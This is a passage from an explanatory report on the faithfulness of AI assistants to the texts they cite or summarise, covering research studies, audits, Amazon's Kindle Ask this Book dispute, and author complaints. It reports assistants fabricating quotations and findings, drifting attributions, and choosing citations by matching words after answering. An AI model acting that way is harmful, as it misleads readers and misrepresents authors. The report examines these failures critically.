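Scores were lowest with chunks of one or two sentences and usually peaked at four or eight. When Llama 3.3 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences in all, it scored 0.37 with single-sentence chunks and 0.67 with chunks of eight. Longer chunks have some advantage in precision, since eight sentences are more likely than one to include something relevant. But in all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, the best chunk size was larger than the smallest available. The correctness of the answers hardly changed.

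In one example, a model correctly answered a question about a family relationship but cited only the sentence containing the name "Alberic III", not the sentences after it that establish the relationship. This could easily happen with a book, where the sentence stating an opinion may come well after the one that identifies whose opinion it is. A cited paragraph takes longer to read than a sentence, but it is more likely to show whether the answer is right.

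### Whether the model used the passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a model trained to cite retrieved passages, relies on the passages it cites. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a passage that didn't otherwise support the claim, and asked the question again. If the model now cited that passage, it had probably chosen the citation by matching words instead of reporting where the information came from.

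Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and added a control without the planted words. The control shows that the 55% is hard to interpret because a passage the answer already cites for one claim will probably appear in the new answer with or without the planted words. For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the planted words moved the citation in 2.9% to 14.8% of cases, depending on the set of questions.

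In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article was still available. The model did not rely on the summary for its answer, and the summary does not support it, so an attentive reader could catch the error.

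The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model may have learned about Ledger from the article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model was instructed to answer from the passages, one of which contained the planted words. Neither study used a book or a leading current assistant, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often such an assistant adds quotations after writing its answer.

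Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three versions of the same Qwen model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers. None was detectably better at citing, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. This isn't surprising, since the rewards did not depend on which passage the model cited.

### Whom models credit with a quotation

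Readers also ask who wrote a line, often without supplying the source text. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models this question without web search. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but named the right author for only about 25% to 27% of the quotations in one collection and 21% to 23% in another. The collections include many little-known authors, so models would probably do better on famous lines.

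Models tend to recognise famous authors more often, so the researchers matched authors from different groups by the number of Google results for their names. Even so, GPT-5.1 and Claude were about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for White women, Black men or Black women. The matching is imperfect because search results only roughly indicate how often an author's work appears in training data.

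Models also differed in how often they mentioned an author. When asked only to summarise the context in which a quotation was written, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47% of quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. When the researchers supplied the author's name with the quotation, it failed to give the right name about 4% of the time for either group. Some weaker models still showed a gap, including Llama 4 Maverick, which failed to name the right author for 15% of quotations by White men and 26% of those by Black women.

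Uploading a book should therefore prevent most errors about who wrote it, but the assistant can still confuse who is speaking within it, as with Calder and the shopkeeper.

### Claims that no single passage supports

Some statements about a book are true even though no single sentence in it states them. A critic may say that a novel treats marriage as a kind of trade, or that its sentences get shorter as the narrator loses control. A work of history may build its thesis over 12 chapters without stating it in full. A quotation can illustrate such a claim, but testing the claim requires knowing how typical the passage is and what the rest of the book contains.

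Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, gave each model a whole novel and a piece of published criticism with its supporting quotation removed, then asked for the missing quotation. On 292 examples from seven novels, including *The Great Gatsby*, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the critic's quotation 64.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 51% of the time. On 40 of these examples, Gemini found 25 and one of the researchers found 22, too small a difference to show that the model is better. Gemini's quotations on these 40 were also about three times as long as the critics', which makes a match easier.

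A quotation marked wrong in this test can still support the critic's argument, because the test accepts only the passage the critic quoted. In one example, a critic argues that the court in *Frankenstein* ignores Elizabeth's defence of Justine. Both the researcher and Gemini chose a sentence about the public turning on Justine after Elizabeth speaks, but the critic had quoted a line about Frankenstein's own gloomy thoughts. Both passages fit part of the argument.

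Checking each passage separately can also make a sound claim look unsupported. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fast and Faithful* that this approach fails when the evidence spans several sections of a document. For example, a book as a whole may leave little doubt that a character gradually becomes crueller, even though no single chapter establishes it.

Claims about what a book leaves out are also hard to verify. If an assistant writes that an economist never discusses housing, no quotation can prove it. The reader can search for "housing", "rent" and "mortgage", and one relevant passage would refute the claim. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the author may have used other words.

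To check a claim about a theme, a reader can ask for passages from several parts of the book and for any that count against the claim. The assistant may still choose badly, but a list that comes entirely from one chapter, or has no passages that complicate the claim, is a reason for doubt.

### Exact quotations that mislead

In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin writes that it seems "absurd in the highest possible degree" to suppose that natural selection formed the eye. He then immediately argues that it could have done so through a series of small improvements, each useful to the animal. An assistant could quote the first passage accurately but wrongly present it as evidence that Darwin doubted his theory could explain the eye, as people did long before language models existed.

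A search of the text will find the quotation, but the reader has to check the paragraphs around it to see who is speaking and whether the author accepts the view. Those paragraphs are usually enough, but when an author sets out an opposing view at length, the reader may have to go back to the start of the chapter.

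## Audits of commercial assistants on documents and news

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) questioned three commercial products about a large set of documents and found two main patterns of error. One was misreporting who holds a view, which an assistant can do without quoting anyone. The test is fairly similar to a reader uploading a book, because the products had the source text and only needed to report its contents.

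### Five questions about 300 documents

The documents were 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. Together they contained about 923,000 tokens, about the length of seven average novels. In July and August 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM the same five questions. These ranged from a broad question about the main arguments for a ban to a request for a point-by-point account of the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with page numbers.

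Each product answered with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted at most 100. Gemini had every document in its context window, while ChatGPT and NotebookLM used retrieval. One of the researchers checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence. Twelve of them (30%) contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% (two of 15 responses) for NotebookLM.

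One common error was to describe a source in a way that nothing in the text supported, while few errors were invented names or numbers. For example, the product claimed that an article was "written for a general audience" and that a court filing was "intended for legal practitioners". These are reasonable guesses, and a more lenient annotator might have accepted them. A guess about why an author wrote a book, or whom the author meant to persuade, could do more harm.

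The other pattern was attribution drift. The assistant turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and presented the worries of someone quoted in a news article as its own claims. Sometimes it hedged with "is seen as" without saying by whom. A journalist who doesn't know that a claim came from a senator can't take the senator's politics into account.

Attribution drift may be worse with a book. A reader who asks what a book argues and gets a plain statement in reply will naturally assume that the author believes it. So even an answer that names nobody can lead the reader to attribute a claim to the wrong person.

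Several of the errors involved fabricated quotations, so Hagar and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations". In another case, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited. The annotator rated half of all the errors as moderate, meaning plausible but clearly false, and another 14% as alarming.

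### How much 40 responses can show

The published counts are inconsistent. They give errors in 4 of 10 responses for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT, but it was ChatGPT that answered only ten times. The labels were probably swapped, and other figures in the paper support this. Each flawed response contained an average of 4 errors for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If Gemini had six flawed responses and ChatGPT four, the total would be

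$$6 \times 4 + 4 \times 1.5 + 2 \times 3 = 36,$$

and the five errors rated alarming would make up 14% of it, as reported. With the labels as printed, the total would be 31 and the share 16%. The 40% rate for both products is the same either way.

The more serious problem is the size of the sample. One can calculate the highest error rate for NotebookLM that is reasonably compatible with two flawed responses in 15. It is the rate $p$ at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

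$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k} p^k (1-p)^{15-k} = 0.025$$

This gives an upper limit for $p$ of about 40%, and the same method gives a lower limit of about 2%. The 95% confidence interval for NotebookLM therefore extends up to the rate observed for the other two products. If all three were equally reliable, NotebookLM would do at least this much better than the others about 7% of the time.

Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the responses as independent when they were answers to the same five questions. ChatGPT and Gemini both made errors at every collection size when asked to compare a Supreme Court ruling with a newspaper article on the case. That question accounts for half of their ten flawed responses.

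Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to the citations it attaches to its claims. That may be right, but the products also used different models and handled documents differently, so the test can't isolate the effect of citations. The researchers describe their results as directional. The results are decent evidence that assistants lose track of speakers in long material, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

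### Summaries that broaden a finding

For overstatement there is a much larger sample. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals. These were 200 abstracts (the short summaries that open scientific papers) and 100 full medical articles, all from leading journals. The researchers looked for three ways in which a summary can widen a conclusion:

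- A finding about particular people becomes a general statement with no quantity attached. In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
- The past tense becomes the present. Coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat in one study, and in ChatGPT's summary it "does not significantly increase" them.
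- A description becomes advice. One team wrote that its findings had implications for government communicators, and Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

Two people coded every text for these features. A third, who didn't know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed.

The table covers the newer models and 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of those abstracts already drew a broad conclusion of this kind, so a model could broaden at most 80. The published percentages are lower because they are shares of all 100.

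| Model | Broadened, plain request (of 80) | Broadened, told to avoid inaccuracies (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 73 (91%) |
| GPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 61 (76%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 67 (84%) |
| GPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 8 (10%) |

Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between Claude's summaries and the original abstracts, and recommend Claude for this reason. But their counts suggest that Claude did overgeneralise, though less than the other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 conclusions and narrowed only two. If it had been equally likely to err in either direction, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 20,000 tries.

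Newer models were often worse than older ones from the same company. On these abstracts, the number of summaries containing a broad conclusion rose from 51 for Llama 2 to 89 for Llama 3.3, and from 19 for Claude 2 to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers suspect that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did, and offers this as another possible reason. Neither explanation has direct evidence, and all the models in the table are now out of date.

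Many of the changes are slight. A summary counts as broader than its source if it has surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the paper has "was associated". Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether claims went beyond the source, not whether they were true, so their rates don't measure serious distortion. The dulaglutide summary is more worrying because it omitted the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week timeframe.

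For the full articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with those experts write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which reports new medical research to doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. Odds are not probabilities, so if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, the figure for the models would be about 55%. The experts were a more demanding comparison than university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate.

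### Asking for accuracy

The summaries got worse when the researchers told models not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across the models given this instruction, the odds of a broad conclusion rose by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and improved.

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that this resembles what happens when someone tries not to think of a pink elephant. Another possible explanation is the length of the summaries. A summary counted as broad if any of its conclusions was broad, so an instruction that led models to write more would have raised the rate even if each conclusion was no more likely to be broad. The analysis didn't adjust for length.

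The result seems to conflict with the Balzac experiment, where "Don't make it up" reduced fabrication in two of four models. But the Balzac instruction also gave the models a specific phrase to use when the text had no answer. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" is vaguer, and a model may not treat a change from "these patients" to "patients" as an inaccuracy.

A more specific instruction helped in one example from *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (Dewri, 2025). Dewri asked GPT-4o to summarise the purposes for which IEEE, a professional association for engineers, collects each kind of personal data under its privacy policy. The policy gives no purpose for emergency contact details, but GPT-4o supplied one, "ensuring your safety". When Dewri asked only for purposes "explicitly stated in the policy", GPT-4o marked emergency contact details as having none.

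In the other examples, GPT-4o left out conditions when it was asked a question rather than for a summary. Dewri asked whether a user can opt out of data collection. GPT-4o said yes, by unsubscribing from IEEE's messages, but under the policy unsubscribing affects only how IEEE uses the information. Dewri also asked whether IEEE would erase a user's data on request under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. GPT-4o again said yes and explained how to apply, but it mentioned the law's exceptions only when Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer." Dewri takes these exceptions from the law itself, so omitting them misled the user about their rights but wasn't necessarily unfaithful to the policy.

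Both were yes-or-no questions, and both times the model answered yes when the claim was only partly true. Dewri used four examples from a single policy of 2,807 words, which can't show how often this happens. But people also ask yes-or-no questions about books, such as whether an economist supports free trade, and the accurate answer is often yes, with conditions.

These sources were all short. An abstract has a few hundred words and the policy has fewer than 3,000, so the models had the entire text and still dropped qualifications. In a book, a qualification may be several chapters away from the claim, which should make it easier to miss. On the other hand, medical abstracts follow strict conventions about tense and scope, while books often contain broad generalisations already, which leaves a model less to broaden. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

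### The wrong article, or a wrong account of the right one

When people ask about the news, the assistant usually has to find its own sources. It can fail to find the right article, or find it and misreport it. If a reader has already supplied the book, only misreporting matters.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to study how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to a set of 30 questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. A significant issue is one that could "materially mislead the user", according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025).

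Significant problems with sources, such as missing links or links that didn't support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%, missing context 14%, and confusing opinion with fact 6%. Someone asking about an uploaded book doesn't need links to news sites, so the 20% for accuracy is a better guide than the overall 45%.

Even the 20% mixes the two causes. When a BBC journalist asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was underway in Oxford, and its source was a BBC article from 2006. Copilot's mistake was to choose an article almost 20 years old. In other cases, the assistant had a suitable source and misreported it:

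- Gemini stated that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". In the White House document it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.
- ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The source correctly gave the words to Ukraine's economy minister.
- Copilot presented it as a fact that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview with a Czech politician, so this is attribution drift again.
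- ChatGPT gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in the UK and Europe, when it was the number for the UK alone.

An assistant could make any of these mistakes with a book. Perplexity found nothing about an alleged gesture by Elon Musk on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk hadn't made it. An assistant could similarly claim that an economist opposes rent control because the economist's book never mentions it.

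The EBU doesn't report how many of the inaccurate answers had each cause. Its journalists were judging accounts of their own organisations' work, which helped them spot errors but also gave them a stake in the result, since the broadcasters use the findings to argue for tighter regulation of AI companies. The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. In the BBC's set of answers, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests, while the share with a significant accuracy issue fell less, from 31% to 25%.

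Over 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions that a model had written from each day's BBC articles in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 95.6% correct, while GPT-5 scored 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. Three models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, using a majority vote. One of the three, Gemini 3 Pro, was also among the chatbots tested.

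| Cause | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers | Share of all 12,600 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant enough | 581 | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Used a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable format | 137 | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| Overrode the source with its own reasoning | 123 | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 67 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
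| Misread the correct source | 49 | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Confused dates or used old information | 27 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Dropped or misapplied a qualifier | 23 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The two largest causes are failures to find the right article. In one case, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, but the chatbot found an English-language site that gave 10% to 12% and answered 10%. It reported that site faithfully. The last five rows are errors a chatbot could make even after finding the right article, and they total 289, or 2.3% of all answers.

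This figure probably underestimates how often chatbots misreport what they have found. Each question asked for a single fact, and a chatbot that chose the right option got full credit even if its explanation distorted the article. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. Some correct answers didn't depend on reading an article, since the chatbots got 51% to 61% of the US and Canada questions right with web search switched off. The causes of the errors are also uncertain, because the three models used to classify them all agreed on only 54.5% of cases.

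Still, the assistants were much better at reading a source than at finding the right one, which is encouraging for readers who supply the text and want a specific fact from it. The advantage shrinks if the assistant searches the book in chunks, because it can then retrieve the wrong passage and report it faithfully, much as the chatbot did with the sailors.

### Questions that contain a mistake

Readers often misremember what they are asking about. Suzgun and colleagues tested how four of the chatbots handle such mistakes, using 100 questions that each had one fact altered. One question attributed a figure to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but the article attributed it to a different organisation. The right response was to choose "Insufficient information to answer".

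Accuracy fell from 96% to 70% for Grok 4 and from 88% to 19% for GPT-5. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which noticed it most often, accepted it 20% of the time. The accuracy scores somewhat overstate the problem for a reader, who is at least warned when a model points out the mistake, even if the model then chooses the wrong option. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out the mistake in 78% of cases but chose the right option in only 46%.

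The equivalent for a book would be to ask why Ruth Calder believes that trade follows the car. An assistant that accepts the premise will invent reasons for an opinion that Calder rejects. Having the whole book should make the false premise easier to catch than it was for chatbots searching the web, but GPT-4o still accepted about a quarter of the false claims in NoCha with the full novel in its context window.

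### Why the error rates can't be ranked

The audits measure different things, so comparing these rates does not show, for example, that assistants are worse with news than with documents.

| Audit | What counts as an error | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagar and colleagues | Any statement the documents don't support | One researcher | 30% of responses |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | A conclusion broader than the abstract's | Two coders, with a third checking a sample | 18% to 89% of summaries that could be broader (newer models, plain request) |
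| EBU | Anything that could materially mislead, including poor sourcing | Journalists at the broadcasters | 45% of answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Choosing the wrong option | A program | 4% to 31% of answers, depending on the chatbot |

Suppose a reader asks how Harwick's shops did after the street closed to cars, and an assistant replies, "Closing streets to cars raises takings. In Harwick, they rose by a tenth." Peters and Chin-Yee would count this as an error because it turns a finding about one street into a general rule in the present tense. Hagar and colleagues probably would too, since Calder makes no such general claim. An EBU journalist would have to decide whether the first sentence could materially mislead, and might also mark the answer down for lacking a link. The assistant would get full marks on a multiple-choice test about the size of the rise.

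Three of the four audits also count a whole response as flawed if it contains even one error. As with the book summaries in *FABLES*, this makes longer answers look worse.

The same model can get very different results on different tests. GPT-5 made errors in 40% of its responses about TikTok but only 15% of its answers about the BBC's news. GPT-4o had significant issues in 36% of its answers in the EBU study, where it powered the free version of ChatGPT. In a separate test, it broadened 60% of the medical conclusions it could have broadened.

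Comparisons within one audit are safer, but they also depend on what counts as an issue. In the EBU's overall count, Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Much of that gap came from its handling of sources, since 42% of its answers did not link directly to any source. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers.

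## Authors' complaints and the dispute over Amazon's book assistant

None of these audits tested an assistant that works inside the book. Amazon released one, Ask this Book, in December 2025. It answers readers' questions about the book they have open in the Kindle app. Authors objected almost at once, mainly because Amazon hadn't asked them.

### What Ask this Book answers

Readers can use Amazon's assistant by highlighting a passage and asking for an explanation, or by typing a question and then following up. Amazon advertised answers about plot details, relationships between characters, and themes. According to Engadget's *Kindle's in-book AI assistant can answer all your questions without spoilers*, the feature covered thousands of bestselling English titles at launch. The answers are short, and only people who have bought or borrowed the book can get them. Readers can't copy or share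 the answers, according to an Amazon statement in Reactor's *New Kindle Feature Uses AI to Answer Questions About Books* (2025).

Amazon promised that the assistant "only reveals information up to your current reading position", but it doesn't seem to have worked that way at first. According to Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad practice in publishing, the Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, observed that the feature originally answered questions about the whole book. After complaints about spoilers, it appeared to use only the text already read, and it often replied that it didn't have the information. Amazon may have fixed a fault or changed its mind about how much to reveal.

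The limit changes what counts as a faithful answer. A summary of the whole of *Divine Rivals* should include the revelation that Roman and Carver are the same man. But a reader who hasn't reached that point should get an answer that treats them as two people, since the book has presented them that way so far.

The limit could do real harm with a book that makes an argument. Suppose a reader of Ruth Calder's invented book on town planning stops just after Tom Ellery's warning and asks whether closing the street hurt the shops. The pages read so far contain only a shopkeeper's prediction, so the assistant should attribute it to Ellery or reply that the book hasn't yet given the outcome. If it states as fact that trade follows the car, it gives the reader an opinion that Calder rejects in the next sentence. Few readers of such a book would mind learning its conclusion early.

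### Search or a new kind of edition

Amazon calls the feature "a natural language expansion" of Kindle's existing search and maintains that it needs no licence. It told the Guild that it uses the book's text only as a prompt, and neither keeps the text nor trains the model on it. It also argues that readers have looked up such questions online for years, and that answering them in the app keeps people reading.

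The Guild replies that a tool for analysing and summarising a book may be a derivative use, meaning a new work based on an existing one. Copyright law generally reserves such uses for the rights holder. The Guild compares the result to an annotated edition, which a publisher would have to negotiate for separately. It also fears that Amazon, which dominates ebook sales, could take over the existing market for licensing books for use in chatbots without paying. The Guild wants Amazon to ask permission and pay.

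The comparison with search is fair in that the feature doesn't give the book to anyone who lacks it, but it is weaker in that an assistant writes new sentences, which can misreport the book. A search for "Ellery" may miss a passage, but it shows Calder's own sentences. That difference doesn't settle the legal question, but it is why authors have to worry about faithfulness.

The trade newsletter Publishers Lunch broke the story in *Kindle's New "Ask this Book" Uses Generative AI* (Cader, 2025), which described the feature as an in-book chatbot made without permission. An Amazon spokesperson told the newsletter that the feature was "always on" and that neither authors nor publishers could remove their titles. Most of the agents and publishing executives the newsletter contacted hadn't known it was live.

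Amazon has made a concession in a similar dispute before. In 2009, according to Writer Beware, it added a text-to-speech feature to Kindle that read ebooks aloud. Rights holders protested that this infringed their audio rights. Amazon insisted that the feature was legal but let them turn it off for individual titles.

### Whether the answers are accurate

Permission and accuracy are separate questions. A licensed assistant could misreport every book it covers, and an unlicensed one could be perfectly faithful.

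Amazon told the Guild that the responses are based only on the text of the reader's book. That statement covers what text the model receives, but not how accurately the model reports it. The experiments with altered facts showed that a model can be given a passage and still answer from what it learned in training. The Guild suspects, without confirmation, that the feature uses retrieval. If it does, the search could also miss the passage that answers the question, even when that passage is in the pages already read.

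Before the launch, Amazon cautioned that results might vary with a book's style, according to Android Authority. It did not answer the newsletter's question about protections against hallucinations. Publishers Weekly raises accuracy as an open problem, but neither its report, the Guild's statement, nor the launch coverage in Engadget and Reactor gives an error rate. The audits of other assistants are a poor substitute, because short answers about a single book leave less room for mistakes than long answers about 300 documents. Anyone testing the feature will have to write down or photograph the answers, since Amazon blocks copying. They should also ask each question at several points in the book, because the assistant has different text available at each one.

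### Where things stood in late 2026

Amazon was still rolling out the feature almost a year after its launch. TechRadar's *Amazon's 'Ask this book' feature is finally rolling out to Kindles* reported on November 2, 2026 that it had begun to appear on that year's Kindle e-readers, perhaps only in the United States. TechRadar says the original release was limited to the iOS app, while the Guild and Publishers Weekly wrote that it also covered some Kindle devices.

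Amazon doesn't seem to have changed its position on permission. Entangled Text's *AI reading assistants are answering questions inside* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software, still described the feature in late October as impossible to switch off. The item is weak evidence because it repeats another site's report.

Audible, Amazon's audiobook subsidiary, has a similar feature called Ask a Question. Albanese (2026), in *Audible Harnesses AI to Expand Features for Listeners*, reports that Audible first tried it on public-domain books and some of its own productions, with input from creators, and planned a broader US rollout from December. Authors who publish through ACX, Audible's marketplace for producing audiobooks, can withdraw their titles, according to Entangled Text's *Audible adds AI-voiced audiobook overviews as Recaps and Ask a Question widen* (2026). Amazon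 says it refuses an opt-out on Kindle to keep the reading experience consistent, but Audible apparently doesn't require the same consistency.

Two other companies give authors more say than Kindle does. Spotify's *Audiobooks recaps* explains how publishers can turn off its AI summaries for one title or a whole catalogue. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, told Publishers Weekly that it wouldn't offer its VoiceChat feature on a publisher's books without consent.

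| Feature | Books covered | Can authors or publishers refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask this Book (Kindle) | Thousands of English titles | No |
| Ask a Question (Audible) | Selected US titles, with more from December 2026 | Yes, for titles on ACX |
| Recaps (Spotify) | Selected English audiobooks | Yes, for one title or all |
| VoiceChat (ElevenLabs) | Books that independent authors publish on its app, and files that users upload | It needs a publisher's consent, but users can upload files themselves |

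ALLi, an association of self-publishing authors, prefers Spotify's openness to Amazon's approach. But an opt-out is weaker than consent because it protects only authors who know the feature exists. ElevenLabs comes closer to asking authors' permission, although a listener can still upload a book whose author has never heard of the company.

Consent also doesn't make the answers more faithful. Listeners can use Audible's *Ask a question while you listen* to ask about a book's historical background as well as its story, so an answer may combine the author's account with information from elsewhere. Audible's new "discovery overviews" draw on synopses, catalogue data and reviews, so a reviewer's mistake could end up in a narrated introduction meant for people who haven't read the book yet.

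If Amazon let authors opt out of its assistant, some of their books might be represented less accurately. Meru Gokhale, a former Penguin publisher who now runs Editrix.ai, argues in Publishers Weekly that readers will go elsewhere if publishers refuse to meet the demand for such tools. Someone who can't ask inside the Kindle app may type the title into a general assistant, which then has no text to work from. If the book is little known, the answers could well contain more invented details. Authors who want accurate answers therefore have some reason to want readers to have an assistant that works from the text, though it doesn't follow that authors should lose the choice.

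### A recap that every viewer could check

In December 2025, Amazon paused its AI-generated Video Recaps of television series because the one for *Fallout* contained errors. The website io9, quoted by Reactor, called it "garbage filled with mistakes". Engadget suggested that readers also double-check Kindle's Recaps, which are written summaries of earlier books in a series.

The video recaps were a different product, so their failure is little evidence of how often Ask this Book is wrong, but it does show how an error can come to light. People who had watched *Fallout* could compare the recap with the series and point out the mistakes in public, and Amazon had a specific video to take down. An answer in the Kindle app goes to one person, who usually hasn't finished the book and so may not notice a mistake.

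### A finding that wasn't in the paper

Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, recounts asking Claude in April to summarise a 2018 paper co-written with a colleague, Kirsten Jack. Claude replied that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poems about environmental change, written in workshops with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It did not look at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. Claude also wrongly dated the paper to 2019.

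Illingworth doesn't say whether Claude had the paper or only its title. The wrong year slightly suggests that it had only the title, because a copy of the article would normally show when it was published. The title begins "Rhyme and reason", which might lead a model without the text to guess that the paper was a study of memory. But models also misreport texts they have been given, so we can't tell which happened here, though the finding is fabricated either way.

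Illingworth says only the paper's author would have noticed the error from the summary alone. Anyone who opened the paper could have searched for "27" in a minute or two, but the summary read like an ordinary abstract and gave readers no reason to check. Illingworth now finds that assistants invent references much less often and that the usual problem is overstatement, such as turning a correlation into a cause or presenting a limitation the researchers admitted as one of their main findings.

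### Errors that pass into print

The second case is Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe, which came out in May 2026. Five days later, a *New York Times* reporter asked for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher. The newspaper soon reported that the book contained quotations made up by AI. Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that 26 quotations did not hold up. AI may not have invented all 26, since a quotation can also fail because its words were altered or it was attributed to the wrong person.

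Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language, and had disclosed this in the acknowledgements. The obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, were easy to find and remove. Other errors read naturally and survived five rounds of editing. According to Rosenbaum, AI also "fixed" some quotations while helping with the prose. That is plausible, given that ChatGPT altered a passage of Proust when Poibeau had asked it only to tag the names. A tool that improves sentences may also change the ones inside quotation marks, and an editor looking for awkward prose has no reason to check a quotation that reads smoothly.

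One of the false quotations was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it. If a reader uploads the first edition and asks what Swisher thinks, a faithful assistant will report the false quotation because it is in the book. If the assistant drops Rosenbaum's name and presents the line as Swisher's, the reader won't know which book to check. Another writer may then cite the book, which looks like a better source than a chatbot, and the quotation will appear in a second printed source that relies entirely on the first.

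Rosenbaum corrected the Swisher quotation in a new edition and confirmed the wording with Swisher, but the first edition remains in circulation. Rosenbaum's essay about the affair could itself lead to a misattributed quotation. It quotes ChatGPT's reply to a question about OpenAI's position on truth and credits the line to "ChatGPT, OpenAI", which a careless reader could take for a statement by the company.

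### What two cases can show

These reports are good evidence that such errors happen. In the first case, the source's author found the error. In the second, a reporter who asked for a citation found it after editors and proofreaders had missed it.

Authors' complaints don't show how often assistants get things wrong, because nobody counts the accurate summaries. Dividing Rosenbaum's 26 failed quotations by the book's 400 or more citations wouldn't give an error rate either, because a citation need not include a quotation and AI may have had no part in many of the citations.

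Even rare errors will produce many complaints if enough people use a product. If assistants gave 10 million answers about books in a month and one in 1,000 contained an invented finding, authors could discover 10,000 inventions. They could discover just as many if assistants gave only 100,000 answers but 10% contained an invented finding. Someone who sees only the complaints can't tell these situations apart, so the audits, despite their faults, are better evidence of how often assistants make errors.

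### What an author can get corrected

Authors can ask a newspaper to correct a misquotation, but they will probably never see an assistant's answers about their books, and Kindle readers can't copy those answers to send them on. Kindlepreneur, a marketing site for self-published authors, points out that authors can neither review nor correct Ask this Book's answers.

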